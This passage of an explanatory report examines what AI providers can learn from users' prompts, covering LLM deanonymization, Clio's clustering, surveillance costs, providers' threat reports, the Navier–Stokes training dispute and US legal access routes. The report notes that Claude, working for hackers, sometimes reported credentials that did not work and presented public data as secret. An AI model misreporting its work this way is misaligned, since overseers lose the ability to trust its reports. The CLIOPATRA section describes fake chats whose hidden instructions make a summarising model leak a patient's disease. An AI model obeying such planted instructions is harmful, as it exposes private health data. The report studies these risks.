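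By 2026 researchers had moved from inferring people's attributes to identifying them by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, and about 90 percent of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent would probably identify fewer people with something to hide, because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, they may be more careful than people who publish their own names.

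Their second test used data closer to a provider's records. Anthropic had published interviews in which an AI model asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their research, with some details redacted. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews with the 33 scientists who had discussed past projects. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine correct. They could not fully verify the matches, and scientists are easy to find because they publish their work. But an official who uses AI under a private email address gives away similar clues about their job, and governments publish staff directories and the minutes of meetings.

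Clues about a person can also come from material they didn't write. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that ordinary models could infer private attributes from the advertisements a person had been shown. An agent's prompts likewise contain web pages and files that its user didn't write.

These experiments all concern individuals. The same reasoning should work for an organisation, since a question about a rule that applies only to firms with more than 250 employees can indicate the firm's size, and an error message can identify its software. But nobody has measured the accuracy of such deductions about firms or ministries. It may be lower than for individuals, because a model's training data contains millions of examples of how Melburnians write and far fewer of how a company behaves before it closes a factory.

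### Grouping millions of conversations by subject

The first two methods require an analyst to choose an account or a text. Grouping serves an analyst who wants to know what a large population is doing. Anthropic's system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of its features, such as the task or the language, leaving out personal details.
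2. A second program converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then divides the embeddings into groups. It assigns each to the nearest of many centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. A larger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
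4. Clio arranges thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. An analyst explores the result on a map, for example by colouring the groups according to how often Claude refused to help.

When Clio is used for research, it drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues also count facts about a 15-person business as private. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

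Most of these protections are settings that Anthropic can change. When it runs Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final check on summaries, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. These runs have found networks of accounts whose conversations looked harmless individually. Other limits have also changed. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that Clio did not support analysis by geography, and they left business customers out of the published results. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported on use by country and analysed a million requests from business customers.

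Outsiders may also be able to break the protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and tried to learn a patient's disease from its summaries, starting from the patient's age, sex and one symptom. The attacker writes fake chats about a patient with the same details, one fewer than Clio's minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the real patient's chat joins it. Hidden instructions in the fake chats tell the summarising model to mention the disease. In tests with invented patients, the attack succeeded in up to 65 percent of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

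An attacker would need to see the summaries and get enough fake chats into the sample. Summaries became easier to see in August 2026, when Anthropic gave some outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from their studies. Anthropic's outside auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who plant chats.

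OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used categories that its researchers had fixed in advance. A model assigned messages to one of 24 topics and labeled each as work or not, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, according to the HBS AI Institute, and no member of the research team saw what users had written. For some users, the researchers also linked these labels to employment records inside a "data clean room", a closed system that releases only group totals. Fixed categories make it easier to compare one month with another, but they miss any subject the researchers didn't think to include.

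The published findings are fairly mundane. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80 percent of ChatGPT conversations, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53 to more than 70 percent. In the first *Economic Index*, by Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, software development and writing made up nearly half of more than four million conversations with Claude. The economist David Deming, who helped write the ChatGPT study, observed in August 2026 that the same seven work activities dominate AI use in almost every occupation. Broad labels therefore reveal little about what distinguishes a central bank from an insurer. An intelligence analyst would need more specific groups, like those Clio can produce.

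The companies also publish less than they could calculate. OpenAI's public dataset, Signals, is based on 100,000 messages a month. According to its documentation, OpenAI estimates users' sex from their first names and adds random noise to the totals, which limits what anyone could learn about a single message. OpenAI itself can count without the noise. Its paper *From asking to doing* (2026) compares countries and reports that people over 35 increased their share of messages by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia within a year. A company that can produce that figure could also count questions about capital controls from one country's banks in the week before a devaluation.

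Such a count might not predict the devaluation. Google tried to predict influenza from searches with Google Flu Trends, which it opened to the public in November 2008. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method behind it in *Nature* in 2009. They had compared 50 million common search terms with American records of doctors' visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that fitted best. Their estimates were ready within a day, while the official figures took one to two weeks.

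Google Flu Trends soon missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu, which came outside the usual season. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by chance, including searches about high-school basketball, which Americans play in winter. Google had also changed its search engine in ways that altered what people typed. A simple projection from the official figures was more accurate, even though those figures came late. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

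The second problem is especially severe for AI providers because they change their products constantly. Pictures and other media rose to 7.8 percent of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. An analyst who saw only the messages might mistake this for a change in people's interests. Predicting what governments will do is also harder than predicting flu, because flu returns every winter and gives a model many chances to learn, while a country may devalue its currency only twice in a generation.

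### Joining fragments from one organisation

A large organisation's secrets are spread among its staff, and each person may reveal a part that looks harmless. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how cheaply AI agents can profile people, calls the general idea of combining such parts the mosaic effect. The provider is well placed to combine them, since it holds the prompts of everyone in an organisation who uses its models.

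The provider first gathers the prompts from all the organisation's accounts. A business contract lists these accounts, and email addresses or a shared office network can point to others. A model then extracts the people, projects, dates and sums of money in each conversation and links conversations that mention the same ones. Finally, it puts the linked material in order and drafts a report on what the organisation is doing, citing the conversation that supports each claim.

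Suppose a fisheries ministry is preparing for talks with Norway. An economist asks a model what a 12 percent cut in the catch would do to coastal towns. A lawyer asks it how quickly the minister can change quotas by decree, and a press officer asks for help with a 14 March speech on "a fair sacrifice". None of them mentions a decision, and the press officer may not know the 12 percent figure. Together, the three requests suggest that the ministry is ready to accept a cut of about 12 percent and expects a deal by mid-March.

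Comparing every pair of users in a ministry of 500 would take 124,750 comparisons, and each user may have hundreds of conversations. Lermen and colleagues faced a similar problem of scale when they matched large sets of online profiles. They used embeddings to pick a few likely candidates for each person and had a stronger model compare only those. This found 45.1 percent of the links between Hacker News and LinkedIn accounts, with 99 percent of its matches correct. Embeddings alone found 4.4 percent at the same precision, so the method depended on the stronger model's comparisons, which also take the most computation.

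No published experiment has combined the prompts of a real organisation's staff to uncover its plans. The closest example is Clio's discovery of coordinated accounts, but those accounts sent near-identical requests, whereas the economist's and the press officer's prompts share almost no words. The most likely error is a false link, for instance between two teams that both call their project Atlas. A second danger is mistaking an option for the plan, because ministries also prepare for outcomes they do not want. The economist may have studied cuts of 5, 12 and 20 percent, but if they used a spreadsheet for two of them, the provider will see only the other one. A model asked for a coherent story will probably produce one even when the prompts are unrelated or incomplete.

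### The cost of reading everything

Before language models, the volume of traffic protected most people. ChatGPT's users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At ten seconds per message, about 870,000 people would need to work eight hours to read one day's messages.

Now suppose a small model does the reading. Assume that each message, with some context, comes to 1,000 tokens, and that the model costs $0.10 per million tokens, which is what OpenAI charged for input to its small GPT-4.1 nano model in 2025. Then:

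2.5 billion × 1,000 tokens = 2.5 trillion tokens a day

2.5 trillion / 1 million × $0.10 = $250,000 a day

That is about $91 million a year. The model's answers would add little to the cost if each were a label of a few tokens. As a rough check, Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, which would come to $1.2 million a day even if every message were a separate conversation, and Clio writes a description of each conversation instead of just a label.

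By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 700 million in mid-2025, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a report by the newsletter Big Technology. If each user still sent as many messages as in mid-2025, the total would be about 4.3 billion a day and the cost $430,000. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send about 50 percent more messages a day after six months, so the real volume is probably higher. Message length affects the cost even more. Agents send whole files, and if messages averaged 10,000 tokens, 2.5 billion of them would cost $2.5 million a day. A large company or a government could afford any of these sums.

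### False alarms and metadata

Using the results is the harder problem. Suppose the small model looks for messages about a secret negotiation and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that produces about 25 million false alarms daily, or 43 million at the higher estimate for 2026. If one in a million of the 2.5 billion messages is relevant and the model catches 99 percent of those, it finds 2,475 relevant messages a day, with roughly 10,000 false alarms for each one.

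A better model could check the flagged messages. If it reads 10,000 tokens of context for each, at an assumed $3 per million tokens, the second check costs $750,000, three times as much as the first. If it is also wrong 1 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first model's, 250,000 false alarms remain. In practice the errors would overlap. For example, a novelist's realistic scene about a secret negotiation could fool both models for the same reason.

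Filtering by metadata works better because it removes most of the innocent messages before a model processes the rest. The provider knows which accounts belong to a ministry, which country they connect from and when they are active. It may also notice that a personal account often connects from the ministry's network. A ministry with 500 users who each send ten requests a day produces 5,000 messages a day, and a much larger share of them will be relevant, which the table assumes to be 1 in 100.

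| | All messages | One ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 2.5 billion | 5,000 |
| Relevant messages | 2,500 | 50 |
| Relevant messages flagged (99 percent) | 2,475 | about 50 |
| False alarms (1 percent) | 25 million | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.01 percent | 50 percent |

The model is equally accurate in both columns, but the choice of accounts in the second leaves few enough flagged messages for one analyst to read in a morning. PRISM analysts begin with a selector for the same reason. The times of the requests could narrow the search further.

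This favours an observer who already knows whom to watch. Searching the whole population for an unknown spy or terrorist stays in the first column, however cheap the models become. Monitoring a foreign ministry or a chip designer belongs in the second, because the target's importance is already known.

### What a question cannot settle

Thelma Arnold's searches also included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar". A reader of the AOL file might have concluded that she was ill. Arnold told the *New York Times* that she often looked up medical conditions for friends who were worried about their health.

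A prompt shows what someone asked for, but the reason can be hard to determine. A question about evading export controls may come from a smuggler, a customs officer or a student writing an essay. Programmers test their software with invented contracts and negotiations, which can look more complete than real ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot definitively establish a user's intent. They also found that Anthropic's older classifiers had flagged people seeking help with a CV or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

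A signed contract or working source code is stronger evidence than a question because its meaning doesn't depend on why the user attached it, though it could be out of date. Repeated questions on the same subject are also stronger evidence than a single one, since few people spend three weeks on something out of idle curiosity. The best check is a record from outside the provider, such as a payment or a booked flight, which a government is more likely to have than a company is.

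A user who expects to be watched can enter misleading prompts. The fisheries ministry could ask a model to polish dozens of drafts that refuse any cut, hoping Norway's allies will read them. Fake drafts take almost no effort to produce, but the deception fails if the officials doing the real work use the same provider, because their prompts would contradict the fake drafts. The ministry would have to keep its genuine drafts elsewhere, and someone who had followed its accounts for a year might find their absence odd.

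Analysts can also misread material that is complete and sincere, especially if they start from a mistaken suspicion like the one against Tony Fullman. A model could write fluent summaries of a thousand accounts overnight, and an analyst short of time may not read the original conversations.

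## What providers have already learned from their users

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a secret police programme that the company's investigators pieced together largely from one person's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI links this person to Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly wanted help with office work, such as editing periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", their name for covert campaigns to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party and influence opinion abroad.

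### A police programme in one account

In one report, the user claimed that 300 operators in their province worked on these campaigns. Others mentioned similar teams in other provinces, so the national staff would be at least in the hundreds. The operators ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks such as Weibo and on more than 300 foreign platforms.

The user referred to over 100 tactics. For example, operators flooded critics' conversations with irrelevant posts and filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended. Offline, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if the posters were genuine.

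In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user proposed six lines of attack, on subjects such as immigration, the cost of living and Takaichi's supposed links to the far right. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report followed the structure of the plan but no longer mentioned Inner Mongolia.

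The same account contained both the proposal and the later report, so OpenAI could see that most of the proposal had survived. OpenAI's investigators then searched the public internet for traces of what the user had described.

| What the user described | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| A hashtag against Takaichi meaning "right-wing symbiont" | The hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025, with memes on the campaign's themes |
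| A website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" with private details of over 20 dissidents | The same phrase in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024 |
| A fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian | A Voice of America article from October 2023 about such messages spreading that August |
| Thousands of complaints to X about the dissident Hui Bo, and dozens of accounts imitating Hui's | Hui's account under restriction in November 2025, and imitations among X's search results |
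| Fake accounts in dissidents' names on Bluesky | Five imitations of Hui, all created on 5 December 2024 |

Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. The fake obituary had been in the news for two years, so anybody could have put it in a report. The hashtag is better evidence because hardly anyone had seen it. No video on the YouTube channel that used it had more than four views by late November, and most of the posts on X and Pixiv drew no reaction. An outsider is unlikely to have come across it and claimed it as their own work. The order of events is stronger evidence still, since the user had proposed the themes about two weeks before the accounts began posting about them.

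OpenAI could not confirm many of the other claims. According to the user, Chinese operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States. The user also quoted a security official on an attempt to use forged American county court documents to get a social media company to remove content. OpenAI found no public trace of either. Only X would know who had complained about Hui, and OpenAI could not establish whether the province's teams had tested Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

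People who write status reports also have a reason to exaggerate, but some of the user's figures were unflattering, so an official inventing successes is unlikely to have made them up. Their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3 percent, had received over 300 shares or comments. The platforms had removed almost 200 accounts in the first days of the campaign against Takaichi.

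The case rests on one user account, whose owner worked in one province and described a programme that apparently covers the country. The user disclosed the programme to OpenAI while seeking help to improve the writing of a report. The content that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models, and the user described police teams that relied mainly on open-weight models running on their own computers. OpenAI therefore saw the programme's paperwork but almost none of its operations.

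### What other groups gave away

The same publication describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients and to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The user also sketched options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming street protests. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year.

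OpenAI found social media posts that exactly matched the comments the user had generated. It found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, which may have been sales pitches that nobody bought. A client's reply or a payment would have shown whether anyone had bought them, but the user had no reason to show either to ChatGPT.

Criminal businesses have been just as open. One group, probably based in Cambodia, defrauded Indonesian men through a fake dating service and used ChatGPT for its bookkeeping and daily reports. The reports listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the amount the group hoped to take in a final payment. Some users in Cambodia asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

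State hackers reveal different things because they use models to carry out their work as well as to write about it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic learned from the sessions who the targets were and that the hackers had broken into a few of them. It also estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic could see the whole list of targets and warn them, while an organisation under attack normally sees only what happens on its own network.

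In the sessions, Claude also sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret information it had found. An analyst who trusted its notes would have overestimated what the hackers had achieved. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account, including its reasons for blaming China.

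In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team summarised how a wider range of government-backed hacking groups had used its Gemini models. Iranian groups were the heaviest users. North Korean users asked about the South Korean military and cryptocurrency. They also researched jobs and drafted cover letters, which fits the North Korean practice of placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. Google could infer from the questions what each government wanted to know.

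The companies look for misuse and choose which cases to publish. Their publications mostly cover China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with ordinary criminals. They have not published a comparable study of a friendly government's finance ministry, although its drafts would reach them in the same form as the Chinese user's reports.

OpenAI also banned the accounts it wrote about, so it could no longer see what their users were doing. An intelligence agency with the same access would probably have let the user continue polishing reports so that it could keep watching.

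### Officials' and companies' prompts in public

Better evidence of what ordinary organisations type comes from leaks and official releases. In March 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division allowed its staff to use ChatGPT. *Economist Korea* reported that within about three weeks, employees had pasted in source code from an internal database, code for spotting defective equipment, and a meeting transcript to be turned into minutes. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned such tools, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on another company's servers.

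*Business Insider* reported in January 2023 that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff against giving ChatGPT confidential information, after seeing answers that closely resembled internal Amazon material. The resemblance could have been a coincidence, because ChatGPT can produce plausible code for common tasks without having seen Amazon's code.

Government material has reached ChatGPT too. In March 2025 a contractor for a flood recovery programme in New South Wales uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows with the personal details of up to 3,000 people. That summer Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, as *Politico* reported in January 2026. The documents were not classified, but the uploads set off automatic security warnings. His agency advises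 other government agencies on protecting their networks, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain such uploads.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* published some of the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. Although none of this is secret, a lobbyist would have liked to know which policy problem was on the minister's mind and which explanation of it he had just read.

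Some users published their own conversations without realising it. In July 2025 *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made a shared chat discoverable. OpenAI removed the option shortly after the report. *Forbes* reported in August that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

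The investigative journalist Henk van Ess searched the ChatGPT conversations and found one from a user who claimed to be a lawyer for a multinational energy group. The user said the group wanted land in the Amazon for a dam, and asked how to get the lowest possible price from the indigenous people living there. If the user was telling the truth, those people could have read the group's negotiating aim on the open internet.

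In all these cases the information became public through a user's mistake, a journalist's source or a legal request. The provider did not publish it or, as far as anyone knows, use it. The cases show that providers hold such material, but not whether they benefit from it. The most detailed public test of that question so far is a dispute among mathematicians.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether the equations can break down, with the speed of some part of the fluid growing without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a fluid. In the "forced" versions of both problems, a smooth outside force also acts on the fluid.

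Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, had collaborated privately on these problems for about a year. They used several AI systems, including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all the project's drafts into Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a proof that the forced Euler equations can break down. They announced it on the night of 7 September. About 12 hours later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the full Navier–Stokes problem.

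Buckmaster had spoken to OpenAI researchers on 6 September, before either announcement. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it access to them. The researchers told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer. He wrote in the same statement that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

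OpenAI replied in its announcement on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It admitted that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. On the evening of 9 September the company gave the *New York Times* a firmer statement, saying "categorically that it is impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

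The pair's work could have helped OpenAI in three ways. Its staff could have read the drafts, its models could have learned from them in training, or its managers could have heard that somebody was close to a solution. Much of the public argument did not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Staff reading

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's staff read the drafts. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, telling reporters: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on high-security computers without live access to the web. Anyone who read the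 drafts would have had to do so deliberately. Other employees might have noticed, and the company's access records should show it, so a flat public denial would have been a serious risk for OpenAI if staff had read them.

But one of OpenAI's assurances turned out to be incomplete. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck described the proof as made "with very little human input". According to OpenAI's published account, however, its staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the model's Euler result as a starting point, and passed useful insights from one group of agents to another. This shows why Buckmaster might want more than an informal answer, though it has no bearing on who read the drafts.

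### Training

OpenAI's statements are more compatible with users' data having an influence through training. The blog post *your data never left your computer* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, confirmed its general practice of using feedback and de-identified data from users to improve ChatGPT and Codex. Chen added that every company in the field does the same.

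The dates do not rule it out. OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, and switched its agents to a further-trained version while they were working on the problem. Buckmaster questioned the 28 August date in a follow-up post that eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces.

OpenAI's categorical denial covers 9 July to 9 September, the period that matters most because it includes the August breakthrough. It does not cover the earlier sessions, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although Alpöge worked on the same project. The company's two statements are compatible if, for example, the newest user data in its training set came from before July.

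The earlier sessions were probably less useful to a competitor. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of the year and consisted largely of improving preliminary results. A model that learned from those sessions might have picked up the pair's general approach, but that was already in print. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea.

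Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because OpenAI had solved the forced version of the problem. He knew of almost nobody else attempting it, and he doubted that a model would choose this direction within days of receiving the problem statement. Scientific American confirms that OpenAI's full solution used a method similar to the pair's. But the official statement of the prize problem lists four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to the different versions. It would therefore have tried the forced version without any hint from the pair. For the Euler equations, OpenAI's model solved the unforced version, which the pair had not solved.

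We would expect about this much similarity whether or not the model had learned from the drafts, so it is weak evidence that the model did. A peculiar error or an unusual lemma that appeared in both proofs and nowhere in the literature would be much stronger evidence, but nobody has publicly identified one.

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, made a similar complaint. On 1 August OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first non-sofic group, an algebraic object whose existence had long been in doubt. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. He asked OpenAI whether these conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while working on the proof.

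Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom received a one-line denial. He later concluded that it had addressed only direct access, and in hindsight called it dishonest. He had become suspicious because the model followed an approach of his own, while most specialists preferred another. He had turned off training on his chats on 29 June, but this did not affect earlier conversations.

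There is an innocent explanation here too, since a model could have learned the method from papers by Thom and Gábor Kun. OpenAI acknowledged that the result drew heavily on their work, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which summarises a report in *The Verge*. Thom does not claim to have proof, but he argues that removing a person's name from a conversation leaves the mathematical idea in place, and that OpenAI should disclose the basis for its denial.

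### Rumour

OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted its effort. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they tried their new model on all the open ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that they had heard Anthropic's models had solved one and "were curious if ours could do it too".

A rumour like this is valuable even if it contains no mathematics, because it changes estimates of what is possible. Suppose a company values a famous proof at $100 million and expects an attempt to cost $10 million. The attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 10 percent. A company that puts the chance at 3 percent won't try, but if it hears that another AI system has just solved the problem, it might raise its estimate to 20 percent and go ahead.

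The real case involved similar amounts. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison calculated that the text the agents generated across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. He compared the episode to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unknown flaw can be enough for others to send their agents looking for it.

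The rumour was enough to start a successful search, even though it was partly wrong about how far Buckmaster and Alpöge had got. They had solved the forced Euler problem, which carries no Millennium Prize. OpenAI says it learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof.

A provider's own records could also contain this sort of clue. A well-known mathematician who suddenly sends ten times as many requests, late at night and with a proof-checking program attached, has probably found something. The provider could see this from metadata without anyone opening a draft. There is no evidence that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress this way, and according to Buckmaster, the rumour spread among colleagues and through the technology industry.

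The dispute has already made some mathematicians more cautious. InternetUA reported in September that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed an open letter criticising AI companies for racing to announce results. It also described a fear that these companies can spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake whoever first finds a promising approach, which gives researchers a reason to keep their work secret.

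### Why outsiders cannot check a denial

Each explanation would need different evidence to confirm or exclude it, and OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence. Its access records should show whether an employee opened the pair's sessions. But an outsider would have to trust that the records were complete and that nobody had seen the same text in another system, such as an abuse monitoring log.

The Next Web points out that the basic facts about training are which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on their data. The mathematicians know which plans they had, but only OpenAI knows what it put into the training set. The Next Web also suggests that OpenAI could release its agents' logs. These might show whether the agents had access to the drafts while they worked, but not what the model had already learned in training.

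De-identifying data can leave even the company unable to find one customer's contribution. OpenAI's remark that it could not rule out an influence may have been true for this reason. Notebookcheck notes that nobody outside the company can audit the setting that turns off training, so users who choose it cannot confirm that their data is excluded.

Finding the sessions in the training set would not prove that they helped the model solve the problem. The most direct test would be to train a second model without them and see whether it also solved the problem. That would cost about as much as training the first. Because the agents explore partly at random, the second model might succeed or fail by luck, so a convincing answer would take several attempts with each model.

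An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could settle some of these questions, particularly whether the sessions were eligible for training and who had opened them. OpenAI announced an outside advisory group on 21 September, but its task is to guide how mathematical results are reviewed and communicated. Courts can force a company to produce records, as the *New York Times* lawsuit showed, but few customers could afford to sue.

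The threat reports, which providers chose to publish, are therefore the strongest evidence that a provider can learn a state's or a company's secrets from its users. No public case proves that a provider has used a customer's prompts to compete with that customer. This is only mildly reassuring, because if it had happened through training, the customer couldn't tell, and the provider might not be able to either.

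## How governments obtain prompts from AI providers

A government that wants to know what a foreign ministry typed into an AI model can order the provider to hand over the prompts, ask for them as a favour, buy copies elsewhere or steal them. The table lists the methods available to American authorities, who have jurisdiction over most of the leading providers outside China.

| Route | Who decides | Standard | What the government gets | Does the user find out? |
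|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Stored prompts, files and answers | If the provider tells them and no court forbids it |
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | Relevance to an investigation | Name, payment details, login times | As above |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to a terrorism or spying investigation | Limited details of the user's identity | Usually not |
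| Section 702 directive | An agency, under rules a court approves yearly | A foreigner abroad who probably has foreign intelligence | Stored and new prompts | No |
| Emergency disclosure | The provider | Good-faith belief in a danger of death or serious injury | What the provider thinks necessary | Sometimes, afterwards |
| Provider's own report | The provider, or Congress for child abuse | Varies | Account details and relevant content | Rarely |
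| Purchase | The agency and the seller | A price | Metadata, or copies taken from the user's side | No |
| Hacking or an insider | The spying state | None | Whatever the intruder can reach | Only if somebody detects it |

### Warrants and subpoenas

American police usually rely on the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (SCA), which governs when communications companies may disclose customers' data and what the government needs to compel disclosure. Under the act, police need a warrant to obtain what a user wrote, but a subpoena is enough for basic account details. The police don't have to tell the user about a warrant, so whether the user is notified depends on the company.

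In a policy that took effect on 1 January, OpenAI (2026) promised to disclose content to American investigators only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. It also promised to tell users before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Investigators can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they obtain the necessary legal documents. These requests don't need a judge's approval, and they can keep chats from being deleted on schedule. xAI has a looser policy that lists a subpoena as one possible kind of legal process, according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026).

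The warrant rule protects AI users only if the SCA covers AI providers. The act covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies provide one or both. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. Brookings also lists OpenAI among the companies the law covers. The lawyers on the panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* mostly agreed, but acknowledged that the act's outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

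The act's rule for remote computing services has a gap. It protects content only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and may not access it for other purposes. A provider that may train its models on a user's chats arguably has another purpose. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) urges Congress to replace such exceptions with a single warrant rule. Federal agents already seem to follow that rule, since they obtained warrants in the two cases Pfefferkorn discusses, one involving OpenAI and the other xAI.

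The US Constitution may also require a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company, such as their bank. The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held, by six votes to three, that the police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location records from a company (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

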